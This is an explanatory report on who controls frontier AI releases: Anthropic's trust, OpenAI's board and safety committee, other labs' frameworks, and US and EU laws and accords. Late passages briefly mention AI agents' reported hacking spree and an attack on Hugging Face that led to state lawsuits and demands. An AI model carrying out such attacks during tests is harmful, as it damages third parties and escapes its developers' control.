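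When the review ended, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines and an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which could help directors learn things that executives would not tell them. Altman also rejoined the board. Under a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the operating company, though nearly all the Foundation's directors sit on that board too. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that these directors aren't really any more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. He doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon, but he thinks a structure has to work for successors who may get on less well with management.

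### How the trust got its seats

The LTBT began as a committee in Anthropic's 2021 investment documents. It wasn't due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to redesign it. In the new design, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, only the trust holds Class T stock, which carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors it could elect was to grow as set dates passed and Anthropic reached funding milestones, and the trust would choose a majority within four years.

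Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic must also notify them of certain actions that could significantly change the company, but it didn't say that these include new models.

The trust's early appointments included Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent. Its appointees became a majority of the board when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Parallax's *The Trust*, an anonymous blog post, dates his appointment to 14 April 2026. Anthropic confirmed the majority in its announcement.

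Four of seven is the smallest possible majority, and the trust doesn't control how its appointees vote. If one of the four sides with the other three directors, the board can approve something the trustees oppose. The trustees can then remove that director, but they can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out.

### Who can override the trust?

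In 2023, Anthropic included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required share would rise as the trust gained seats. Anthropic reasoned that the trust was an experiment, that few such experiments work the first time, and that the company would need less freedom to correct mistakes as the stakes grew.

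Critics found this worrying, largely because Anthropic had published few of the details. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post from the project AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust might be powerless even if nobody intended that, because its purpose is to resist people with enormous financial incentives.

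According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a critic's reading of the company's charter before it went public, changing the trust's powers in the charter required approval by stockholders and by at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven that means six votes, so any two directors could block a change. The critic thought this would protect the trust well against changes to the charter, but not necessarily against changes to the separate agreement that governs the trust.

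Fried took a more favourable view of the investors' power, which he called a kill switch. He and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, argue that trustees who know investors can remove them will push the company in a certain direction, but not too far. Fried expects the trustees to back down if investors strongly object. That may make the trust more stable, but it seriously limits the trust's influence over releases, because investors care most about the profitable ones.

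Anthropic then changed the structure before listing its shares in November 2026. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for the sale, explains that the seven co-founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Any four founders can decide how to cast those votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Ordinary investors can't outvote the founders or the trust.

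| Power | Who holds it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Elect and remove four of the seven directors | The trustees | Founders can help to overrule one appointment |
| Elect the other three | Stockholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes | Four founders can direct those votes |
| Dismiss the chief executive | The board | Dario Amodei has one of the seven votes |
| Overrule the trust | The founders together with employees, as Mowshowitz reads the filing | Needs more than the founders alone |

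The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported Fried's view that a board committee controlled by the founders can help to overrule one of the trust's four appointments. He thought this had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed. But the trust's appointees have a majority of only one, so a single seat can decide a vote. If a dispute over one appointment leaves that seat empty when the board votes on withdrawing a model, and the other directors split three to three, there is no majority for withdrawal and the model stays available.

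The filing also gives employees a class of stock that votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who read the filing closely, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A similar coalition of senior executives and staff defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's founders and staff would apparently have a formal way to prevail.

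The founders and employees may not always agree. The Irish Times noted that some Anthropic employees want the company to train new models more slowly, and employees who strongly opposed a dangerous release could refuse to help the founders override the trustees. Anthropic justifies the founders' votes by saying the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Even if they are, they include the chief executive, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check.

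The balance of power at Anthropic would change again if most of the founders left and their special share disappeared. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Companies have traditionally used this arrangement to fend off hostile takeovers, because it takes longer to replace a majority of directors. Mowshowitz expects that the trust would then run the company.

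### Has the trust used its seats to influence a model?

The trust has appointed directors, but there is no public record of it removing one, or choosing one because of a dispute over a model. That is consistent with Anthropic's 2023 statement that it didn't expect trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions. Anthropic expected them to concentrate on long-range matters, such as making sure the company's leaders had reason to assess future models carefully instead of rushing to be first to market.

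Directors could also influence a release without the trustees intervening. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, cited his experience in a heavily regulated industry when he joined. He might ask good questions about a model because he has had to prove that drugs are safe before selling them.

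Mowshowitz doubts that this is enough. He wrote that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and few of the directors it might rely on have a background in AI safety. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the trust's chair, described its role in terms closer to Mowshowitz's, saying that it appoints directors who will balance Anthropic's commitments to stockholders with its public mission.

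The trustees' independence is also open to question. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee in January 2026 and later left the trust to work for Anthropic. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his judgement as a trustee, and the company can reasonably want to hire someone it respects. But trustees without a financial stake are less independent if some of them expect to get one. A rule against joining the company for a few years after leaving the trust would help.

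### Is removal too blunt for a single release?

Directors would be reluctant to dismiss a successful chief executive over one release, and the chief executive knows it. Suppose a doubtful release does five units of harm on average and dismissing the chief executive does the company fifty. Dismissal isn't worthwhile over one release, but it is if the directors expect the chief executive to override them on the next twenty, which would do a hundred units of harm. The threat of dismissal therefore works better against repeated defiance than against a single act, and a chief executive who rarely defies the board may keep the job.

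WilmerHale found that OpenAI's directors had also expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Later boards are unlikely to make the same mistake, but knowing the risk may make them hesitate even when they should act.

Acting through the trust takes even longer. Trustees who object to a release first have to try to persuade their four directors. If that fails, they have to remove one or more of them and find replacements willing to join the board during a dispute, and the new board then has to meet and vote. If the release is three days away, the trustees' best chance is to call the current directors and persuade them.

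The counter-argument is that executives obey lesser rights only because someone can dismiss the executives. Two earlier arrangements fit this fairly well. The Deployment Safety Board could review models but could not dismiss anyone at Microsoft, which tested GPT-4 in India without the board's clearance. In 2000, Unilever agreed to let independent directors protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. Those directors refused in 2021 to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner, but they couldn't remove Unilever's managers, and in 2022 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel. Fried and Reiter point out that this was the opposite of what the directors had wanted.

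The launch of ChatGPT weakens the argument, though. OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Altman in 2022, as they proved a year later, but by Toner's account they still weren't told about the launch beforehand. Executives have other reasons to respect a board's decision. Engineers might refuse to carry out a forbidden release, and a leaked record of the board's objection would be embarrassing, especially if the model went on to cause harm.

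Lesser rights, such as a right to approve releases, can also make removal easier to use. In 2023 the board had to defend a judgement about Altman's honesty, based on many small incidents, to employees who hadn't seen the evidence. If he had instead released a model after the board formally refused to approve it, the directors could have explained the dismissal in a sentence. Many employees might still have backed him, but investors and the press would have found it harder to call the decision unexplained.

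A board also has options short of dismissal. It can take back, for six months, the authority to approve releases, or directly instruct the head of infrastructure to shut a model down. Either option would leave the chief executive in place and be far less demanding for staff than choosing sides in a leadership contest. But both still depend on someone in the company following the board's order over the chief executive's objection, so directors would have to know in advance which managers would do it.

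Preparation matters even more if the directors decide to dismiss the chief executive. Toner said OpenAI's board told almost nobody in 2023 because it expected Altman to do everything he could to stop the dismissal. WilmerHale criticised the lack of notice. Warning investors and senior staff gives the chief executive time to organise, so boards can't fully avoid this problem. They can at least agree on a successor who supports the decision. OpenAI's board chose Murati as interim chief executive, and within days she was trying to bring Altman back.

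## Do other developers give their boards a say over releases?

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon leave the decision to release a dangerous model to executives, and Google DeepMind leaves it to an internal body that it doesn't name. Meta and Microsoft describe their boards as general overseers, with no right to approve, veto, delay or reverse a particular release. The position at xAI is unconfirmed.

Like OpenAI and Anthropic, all five companies have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve such policies in late 2025, but four of these five companies have since replaced theirs. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) came out in February, after new rules in the European Union, California and New York. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety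 Framework* (2026) followed in April, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) at the end of June. Amazon's undated *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is the oldest of the five.

| Developer and date | Who decides on a release past a threshold | Board's role | Wording relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 17 April 2026 | An unnamed internal body | None specified | "the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable" |
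| Meta, 8 April 2026 | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | General oversight of compliance | Board "provides oversight of the company's product and regulatory compliance" |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Executive Officers or their delegates | General oversight | "independent internal audit and board oversight" |
| Amazon, undated | "Senior leadership" | None specified | Leaders review the safeguards report "as part of a go/no-go decision" |
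| xAI, 30 June 2026 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None |

xAI's directors may still have a role, despite the blanks for the company. Its framework covers the development, deployment and release of models such as Grok. The previous version, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), was meant to comply with California's law.

### Google DeepMind's unnamed approver

On paper, Google DeepMind has the strictest rule of the four. Once a model reaches one of the company's thresholds, Google DeepMind can deploy it externally only after the governance function has accepted the remaining risk. This is an approval right, so the company can't release the model externally if the governance function doesn't meet. At OpenAI, the chief executive can launch a model before the staff advisory group has finished its work.

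The rule also covers some internal use. Google DeepMind sets a lower threshold for significant harm and a higher one for severe harm, and at the higher one staff must also write a safety case. For misuse risks, such as help with a chemical weapon, only external deployment needs approval. For the risk that the model could speed up AI research or undermine human control, "high-risk internal deployments" also need approval. Further development doesn't need approval, although the company must still judge that the model's weights are secure enough.

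Google DeepMind doesn't identify who makes up the governance function in its Frontier Safety Framework. The governance section is three sentences long and refers to responsibilities "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but names no one who holds them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, calls the section "thin" and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

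The approver could be a committee of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, or a group of managers who answer to the executive launching the product. The word "appropriate" suggests that there may be several such bodies, with riskier models going to more senior ones. How much protection the rule provides depends heavily on how independent the approvers are. If Google DeepMind released a harmful model, outsiders wouldn't know whom to ask about the decision.

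Google DeepMind's approver also has wide discretion to approve a release. In judging the remaining risk, the approver may consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. Google DeepMind treats this as one ordinary factor among several and requires no extra approval, whereas Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on this kind of argument. Google DeepMind may also accept weaker security for a model if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, but it writes only "we assess" and doesn't specify who would make that assessment.

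Directors may have a part in changing Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The company reviews the framework at least once a year, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which could well include a board committee, then review the result. These bodies only have to review changes, whereas Anthropic's directors must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. At the end of July 2026, Google DeepMind still listed the April version of the framework as its newest.

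### Named executives at Meta

Meta is much clearer about who decides. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk rate each frontier model's risk before safeguards as moderate or lower, high, or critical. After staff add safeguards and assess the remaining risk, one of the two can ask for more testing, require more safeguards, or approve deployment.

Meta's rules conflict slightly on whether the director can approve a model alone. The description of the decision lets the Chief AI Officer "or" the director approve it, but the section on accountability requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. This probably matters little, since the director works under the Chief AI Officer.

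More important, the same two people rate the danger and decide on the release. A model rated moderate needs no specific safeguards against the catastrophes the framework covers, while one rated high can't be released until safeguards reduce its risk to moderate. For a model near the line between the two, the rating may largely determine whether it can be released. A Meta board member who wanted to challenge a release would need to know the rating, but the framework doesn't require anyone to send it to the board.

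Meta's board "provides oversight" of compliance across the whole company, as the board of any large company does. That oversight does not amount to any of the five rights, not even a right to be notified.

Reports from worried employees may not reach the directors either. Meta is developing a process for staff to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish, to its internal governance staff and the two executives who decide on releases. A complaint that the Chief AI Officer approved a model improperly would therefore also go to the Chief AI Officer. Anthropic's policy is better here because complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one director.

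Meta promises some unusual openness after a decision. It publishes a preparedness report for each major release, which should describe the internal process that recommended the model for deployment. If Meta's board ever took part in that process, the report would be the natural place to disclose it.

### Microsoft and Amazon

At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision whether to deploy a model. Staff who recommend deployment to them must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers can use it safely. Microsoft doesn't name the executives or limit how far down the company they may delegate.

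Microsoft's framework mentions the board once, in a sentence that makes the framework subject to the company's normal corporate governance, including internal audit. Auditors independent of the AI teams could check whether executives followed the rules and tell directors if they hadn't. That would be useful, but the information would usually arrive after a release.

Microsoft also commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't adequately reduce. This is a stronger promise than most, but Microsoft doesn't say who would declare that the risk had become unmanageable. The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework before the company adopts them, and directors have no stated role in that process.

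The new laws seem to have had little effect on boards' say over releases. According to its change log for February, Microsoft added two risks to its framework, brought the range of models it covers closer to that of the laws, and set a new schedule for repeating tests. None of the listed changes concerns who decides or what the board does.

Microsoft's framework doesn't mention the Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review OpenAI's GPT-4 before Microsoft used it. The framework covers models that fall under the new laws and other companies' models that Microsoft has substantially retrained. So an OpenAI model that Microsoft put into a product unchanged would probably not need review under the framework.

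Amazon's rule is vaguer about who decides, but it is more specific about who must be warned. If tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, the testing team must report this to the senior vice-president in charge of the team building the model, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Before a final decision on the launch, "senior leadership" must approve the safeguards and review a report on whether they work.

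The senior vice-president has an interest in launching the model. Including the security chief and the lawyers means at least two other people know about the danger, which is a safeguard if either is willing to object. But Amazon doesn't define "senior leadership", so the person whose team built the model may also help to approve its release. Amazon's governance section does not mention directors.

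These companies have some excuse for leaving directors out. OpenAI and Anthropic do little except build and sell AI, and they gave directors or trustees special roles partly because of their public missions. Amazon's board also has to supervise a huge retailer and a cloud computing business. Its directors could hardly vote on every model, but Amazon could easily add the chair of a board committee to the list of people its testing team has to warn.

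### Meta's delay of Muse

On 15 September 2026, a few days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replied on X that every lab could set its own safe pace. He wrote that Meta had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security". Meta hadn't asked others to go first, he wrote, and had "just" delayed Muse "as part of our day-to-day work". ETV Bharat's Telugu news report *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduced the post.

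There is no sign that Meta's board had any part in the delay. Zuckerberg didn't mention the directors, and neither did ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) or Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026). He didn't say he had made the decision himself either, attributing it only to "Meta" and "we". The phrase "day-to-day work" suggests a management decision, since directors don't do that work.

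It is also unclear what Meta delayed. ETV Bharat's English report calls Muse an AI model, while Infobae calls it a personal AI agent. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company published a safety report on a model called Muse Spark on 8 April, the same day as its new framework. If Zuckerberg meant that model, the delay came before Meta published the framework. If he meant a later product, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk should have been the one to withhold approval.

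Zuckerberg was arguing against an industry-wide slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as a company that could restrain itself. He gave no original launch date and didn't describe the problem Meta had fixed. His claim is still plausible, because many Meta employees would know if it were false and a delay of several months is a large thing to invent.

His broader argument was that labs already have strong incentives to be careful, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, and labs face significant liability if their models cause harm. The first incentive works well when the customer is the one who suffers, but much less well for a model that helps one user in a million make a weapon, because the other users may be happy with it. Liability covers some of that gap, but only if somebody can trace the harm back to the model. A board's say over releases matters most for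 dangers like this, which may not put customers off.

### When the founder controls the votes

If Meta gave its board an approval right and the directors voted nine to three against a model that Zuckerberg wanted to release, he would have to hold it back at first. But he holds most of Meta's stockholder votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Under Delaware's default rules, a stockholder with more than half the votes can usually remove directors without giving a reason, in writing and without a meeting. He could replace the nine, and the new board could approve the model within days.

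Nobody could vote out OpenAI's directors as stockholders in 2023, because a nonprofit has no stockholders, so Altman's supporters had to threaten to leave the company. A controlling founder can replace directors without the staff's help, so the board's power to dismiss the chief executive, which backs most of its other powers, has almost no force. If Meta's bylaws gave the board a say over releases, Zuckerberg could also have that right deleted, because stockholders can amend the bylaws.

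A board right to approve releases would still be useful at Meta. The executives would have to show the directors their evidence, and a refusal would bind the Chief AI Officer and everyone else unless Zuckerberg was willing to overturn it. Overturning it would be embarrassing, because a listed American company has to disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations, and removing nine directors the week before a launch would be hard to explain. The directors also owe their duties to the company, not to Zuckerberg, so they could refuse in good conscience and let him decide whether to remove them.

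In practice, the board could slow Zuckerberg down and make him act in public, but it couldn't stop him if he were determined. That might be enough to prevent a careless release, since a founder who hadn't thought hard about a risk may give way when nine directors object. It would do little if the founder had considered the risk and disagreed with them.

It isn't obvious which board would hold such a right at xAI. xAI LLC issued the framework, and a limited liability company doesn't need a board of directors, since its owners can run it themselves or appoint managers. A right over Grok might therefore have to belong to the board of SpaceX, which took over xAI in 2026 and where Elon Musk has long held most of the votes. The directors would then be in much the same position as Meta's. Infobae reported that Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. He could presumably slow xAI down, or speed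 it up again, without asking anyone.

Founder control can also make a safety delay easier. A chief executive who answers to impatient investors may worry about losing the job if a flagship product is several months late, but Zuckerberg doesn't have to. If the Muse delay happened as he described it, his secure position may have helped. That position would also protect him if he released a model against everyone's advice.

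## Which of these powers can outsiders enforce?

Outside enforcement is strongest for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release under an agreement the company made with California in October 2025. The state can go to court if OpenAI does not comply. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives votes to its board and trust, but the policy is voluntary and no such agreement protects those votes. American and European laws cover more developers, but they mostly require a company to describe who makes decisions about risk and leave that choice to the company.

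The table runs roughly from the promises that are hardest to break to the easiest.

| Source | Does it give a board body a decision? | If the company ignores it | If the company wants to rewrite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's undertakings to California and Delaware | Yes, the SSC may halt a release | Either attorney general can sue, but California's terms set no fine | California must get notice of changes to the SSC's authority |
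| EU AI Act and code of practice | No, only oversight | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | The European Commission can judge the new version |
| California's SB 53 | No | Up to $1 million per violation | It may, if it publishes its reasons within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | It may |
| Delaware duty to monitor | No | Stockholders can sue, and usually lose | It can't opt out |
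| White House accord and the companies' own policies | Sometimes | Criticism, and perhaps a suit for deception | It may |

### What OpenAI promised the two states

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, and it needed two attorneys general not to object. California's Rob Bonta supervises charities that hold assets in his state. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Both let the restructuring go ahead on similar conditions. OpenAI accepted California's conditions in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October.

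Under the memorandum, the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and keeps the authority that the nonprofit's board gave it on 15 September 2024. It can make the company reduce a model's risks, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

These terms go well beyond the Preparedness Framework, which leaves reversals to the full board, and OpenAI's 2024 announcement, which mentioned only a delay. The memorandum lets the committee itself order a halt with no end date. OpenAI hasn't added this power to the framework, so an executive who followed only the framework wouldn't know about it.

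OpenAI also promised a contract between the Foundation and the company that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, consistent with its practice before the restructuring. A full approval right would be stronger than the power to halt, because the company could not release a model until the committee approved it. But "effective" might mean only that the company must obey if the committee objects, and the right might apply to OpenAI's safety procedures rather than to each model.

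The contract would settle this, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed its terms or confirmed that it is still in place, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by the advocacy groups Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. California should have a copy, because OpenAI agreed to send one promptly.

The committee has used some of this authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, refused in 2025 to say whether it had ever halted a release. In May 2026, he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

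This is good evidence that directors have slowed releases at OpenAI, although the campaign found no public details of which models or why. It partly rebuts Robert Weissman's claim that the nonprofit's control was "illusory". Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business. It is weaker evidence about enforcement, because executives may have agreed every time, in which case what happens when they refuse is still unknown.

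The committee's right to information is weaker than its right to halt. Its chair, Kolter, must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's, but he may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He also receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. So if executives tell those directors nothing about a model before its release, these terms don't entitle him to hear about it either, though the unpublished contract might.

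The company must also give the Foundation the staff and research access it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could use this to get technical staff of its own, but Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to play down the committee, but the description is odd because the nonprofit can halt releases.

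OpenAI had until late October 2026 to seat a second director who, like Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. It had not done so by September. Paul Christiano has since described joining that board and the SSC, and he may be the second director.

### If OpenAI breaks its word

If the SSC orders a halt and executives release the model anyway, California can ask the Superior Court in San Francisco, which the memorandum names for disputes, to make OpenAI comply. The memorandum sets no fine, so the state would have to rely on the court's order or on other laws. In Delaware, Jennings could sue on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries. When the deal was announced, she said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", according to Not For Private Gain.

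A judge can act within days in an emergency, but the state first has to learn of the breach. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to report that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) ordered a halt, or that executives ignored one. Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year, but no such commitment covers the SSC.

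The Foundation could enforce the approval contract, since it is one of the two parties. But nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be suing a company they help run. They would be more likely to use their power to remove the company's directors, or settle the matter privately.

OpenAI can't end the memorandum without both sides' written consent. Weakening the SSC may be easier. OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, but there is no minimum notice period. By contrast, it must give 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. Bonta could argue that OpenAI promised the SSC "will continue to have" its power to halt releases. OpenAI could reply that a duty to give notice of changes implies that it may make them.

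California can't easily tighten the terms either. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project has urged Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public. He promised not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, so he has some leverage. But undoing the restructuring would upset investors who have since put in billions of dollars, and a court would be reluctant to order it.

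When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied on other laws. The statutes on the first page of the California Attorney General's complaint concern unfair competition and public nuisance. Attorney General Bonta's office had served a subpoena over OpenAI's incidents at the end of September, according to its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). About seven weeks later, it accused the company of obstructing the investigation and withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company", according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

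The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and to give up any profits from the risky ones, Broadband Breakfast reported. It argues that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive. If that argument succeeds, a company that advertises a safety policy and breaks it could be liable for misleading people, even if the policy itself wasn't binding. The Foundation is a defendant too, so the state can try to question its directors about what they knew.

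Other states have less power over OpenAI. In August 2026 fifteen state attorneys general (2026) wrote to Sam Altman about the Hugging Face attack. They wanted OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show they were safe, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. OpenAI was free to refuse. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) went further and issued a subpoena that defines "OpenAI" to include the Foundation and the board members of its various entities. The subpoena could lead to the disclosure of the directors' own records, but it gives Alabama no say over their decisions.

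### Promises that become law once published

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold only the largest models reach. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and uses governance practices to make sure staff carry all this out.

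The developer must then follow its framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not give boards the power to make any decision about a model. A company's published framework could say that the chief executive alone decides, and the company would comply by following it. If the framework instead said that directors must approve every frontier release, the state could fine the company for releasing a model without asking them. So the law gives some legal force to a board's power, but only where the company has chosen to create that power and describe it in its framework.

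The law does guarantee directors some information. Large developers must run an anonymous channel through which certain employees can report catastrophic dangers, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A company can't remove this requirement by editing its own policy. Quarterly reporting is far too slow for decisions about a pending release, but directors could learn from it about a problem that executives had played down.

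The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The group replied that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law basically just requires companies to adopt a voluntary safety plan of their choice and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

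A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. To comply with SB 53, OpenAI relies on its Frontier Governance Framework, which the campaign Not For Private Gain calls a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The campaign points out that the new framework omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical level. OpenAI replies, fairly, that a company needs room to experiment with policies stricter than the law. The directors' powers to review and reverse decisions remain in the Preparedness Framework, and the new framework only refers readers there for more detail. It is therefore uncertain whether OpenAI would violate SB 53 by ignoring those powers, though a misleading statement about them could still be a violation.

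New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's approach. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must publish their safety practices and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul's rewrite dropped that ban, so companies must explain their decisions but can still decide for themselves whether to release a model.

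Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits. An auditor can compare a company's written rules with what its staff did, and might discover that executives had skipped a review the board was supposed to receive, which would help directors a good deal. But if those rules leave release decisions to the chief executive, the auditor can check only that the chief executive made them.

### Europe's code

The European Union comes closer to requiring a role for the board. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, and developers who don't sign it must still meet the act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

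Signatories must allocate responsibility for systemic risk across all levels of the company. The people who own a risk, usually executives, should be different from those who oversee how the company manages it. The company can assign oversight to a board committee in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body. It must also assign a senior manager who doesn't run the core business to monitor and challenge the risk owners, and give everyone in these roles enough resources.

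Google DeepMind's sentence about responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" closely follows this part of the code, which may explain why the company named nobody in it. OpenAI assigned the European role to the board of its Irish subsidiary.

The code therefore requires a body to oversee the risk, but doesn't give it a vote on any model. A committee that reviewed the process quarterly could satisfy the code while executives kept approving every release.

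The EU's penalties are much larger than those in the American laws. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, that is up to $900 million, or 900 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also restrict a model that it thinks breaks the act, or order the developer to withdraw it from the European market. If executives ignored an American board's objection to a release, the Commission might treat this as evidence of poor risk management, but it has no duty to enforce the board's decision.

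### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

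A company could keep a promise to have a board committee without giving the committee the power to stop anything. OpenAI already had the SSC, and Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, so both would need to change little to meet this part of the accord. Meta would need to change more, because its framework gives its board only general oversight.

OpenAI says its November agreements with four outside assessors are a way of carrying out the accord. thezvi accepts that this is plausible but thinks the agreements fall short of the access Altman had promised. The assessors can't use the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to.

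Unlike auditors, the assessors will not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had proposed a broad survey, but will instead look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's alignment tests, and may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use.

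Under Apollo Research's terms, a problem with the board could stay hidden. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If a researcher told Apollo that executives had ignored a request from the SSC, and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined, but perhaps not what the researcher had said.

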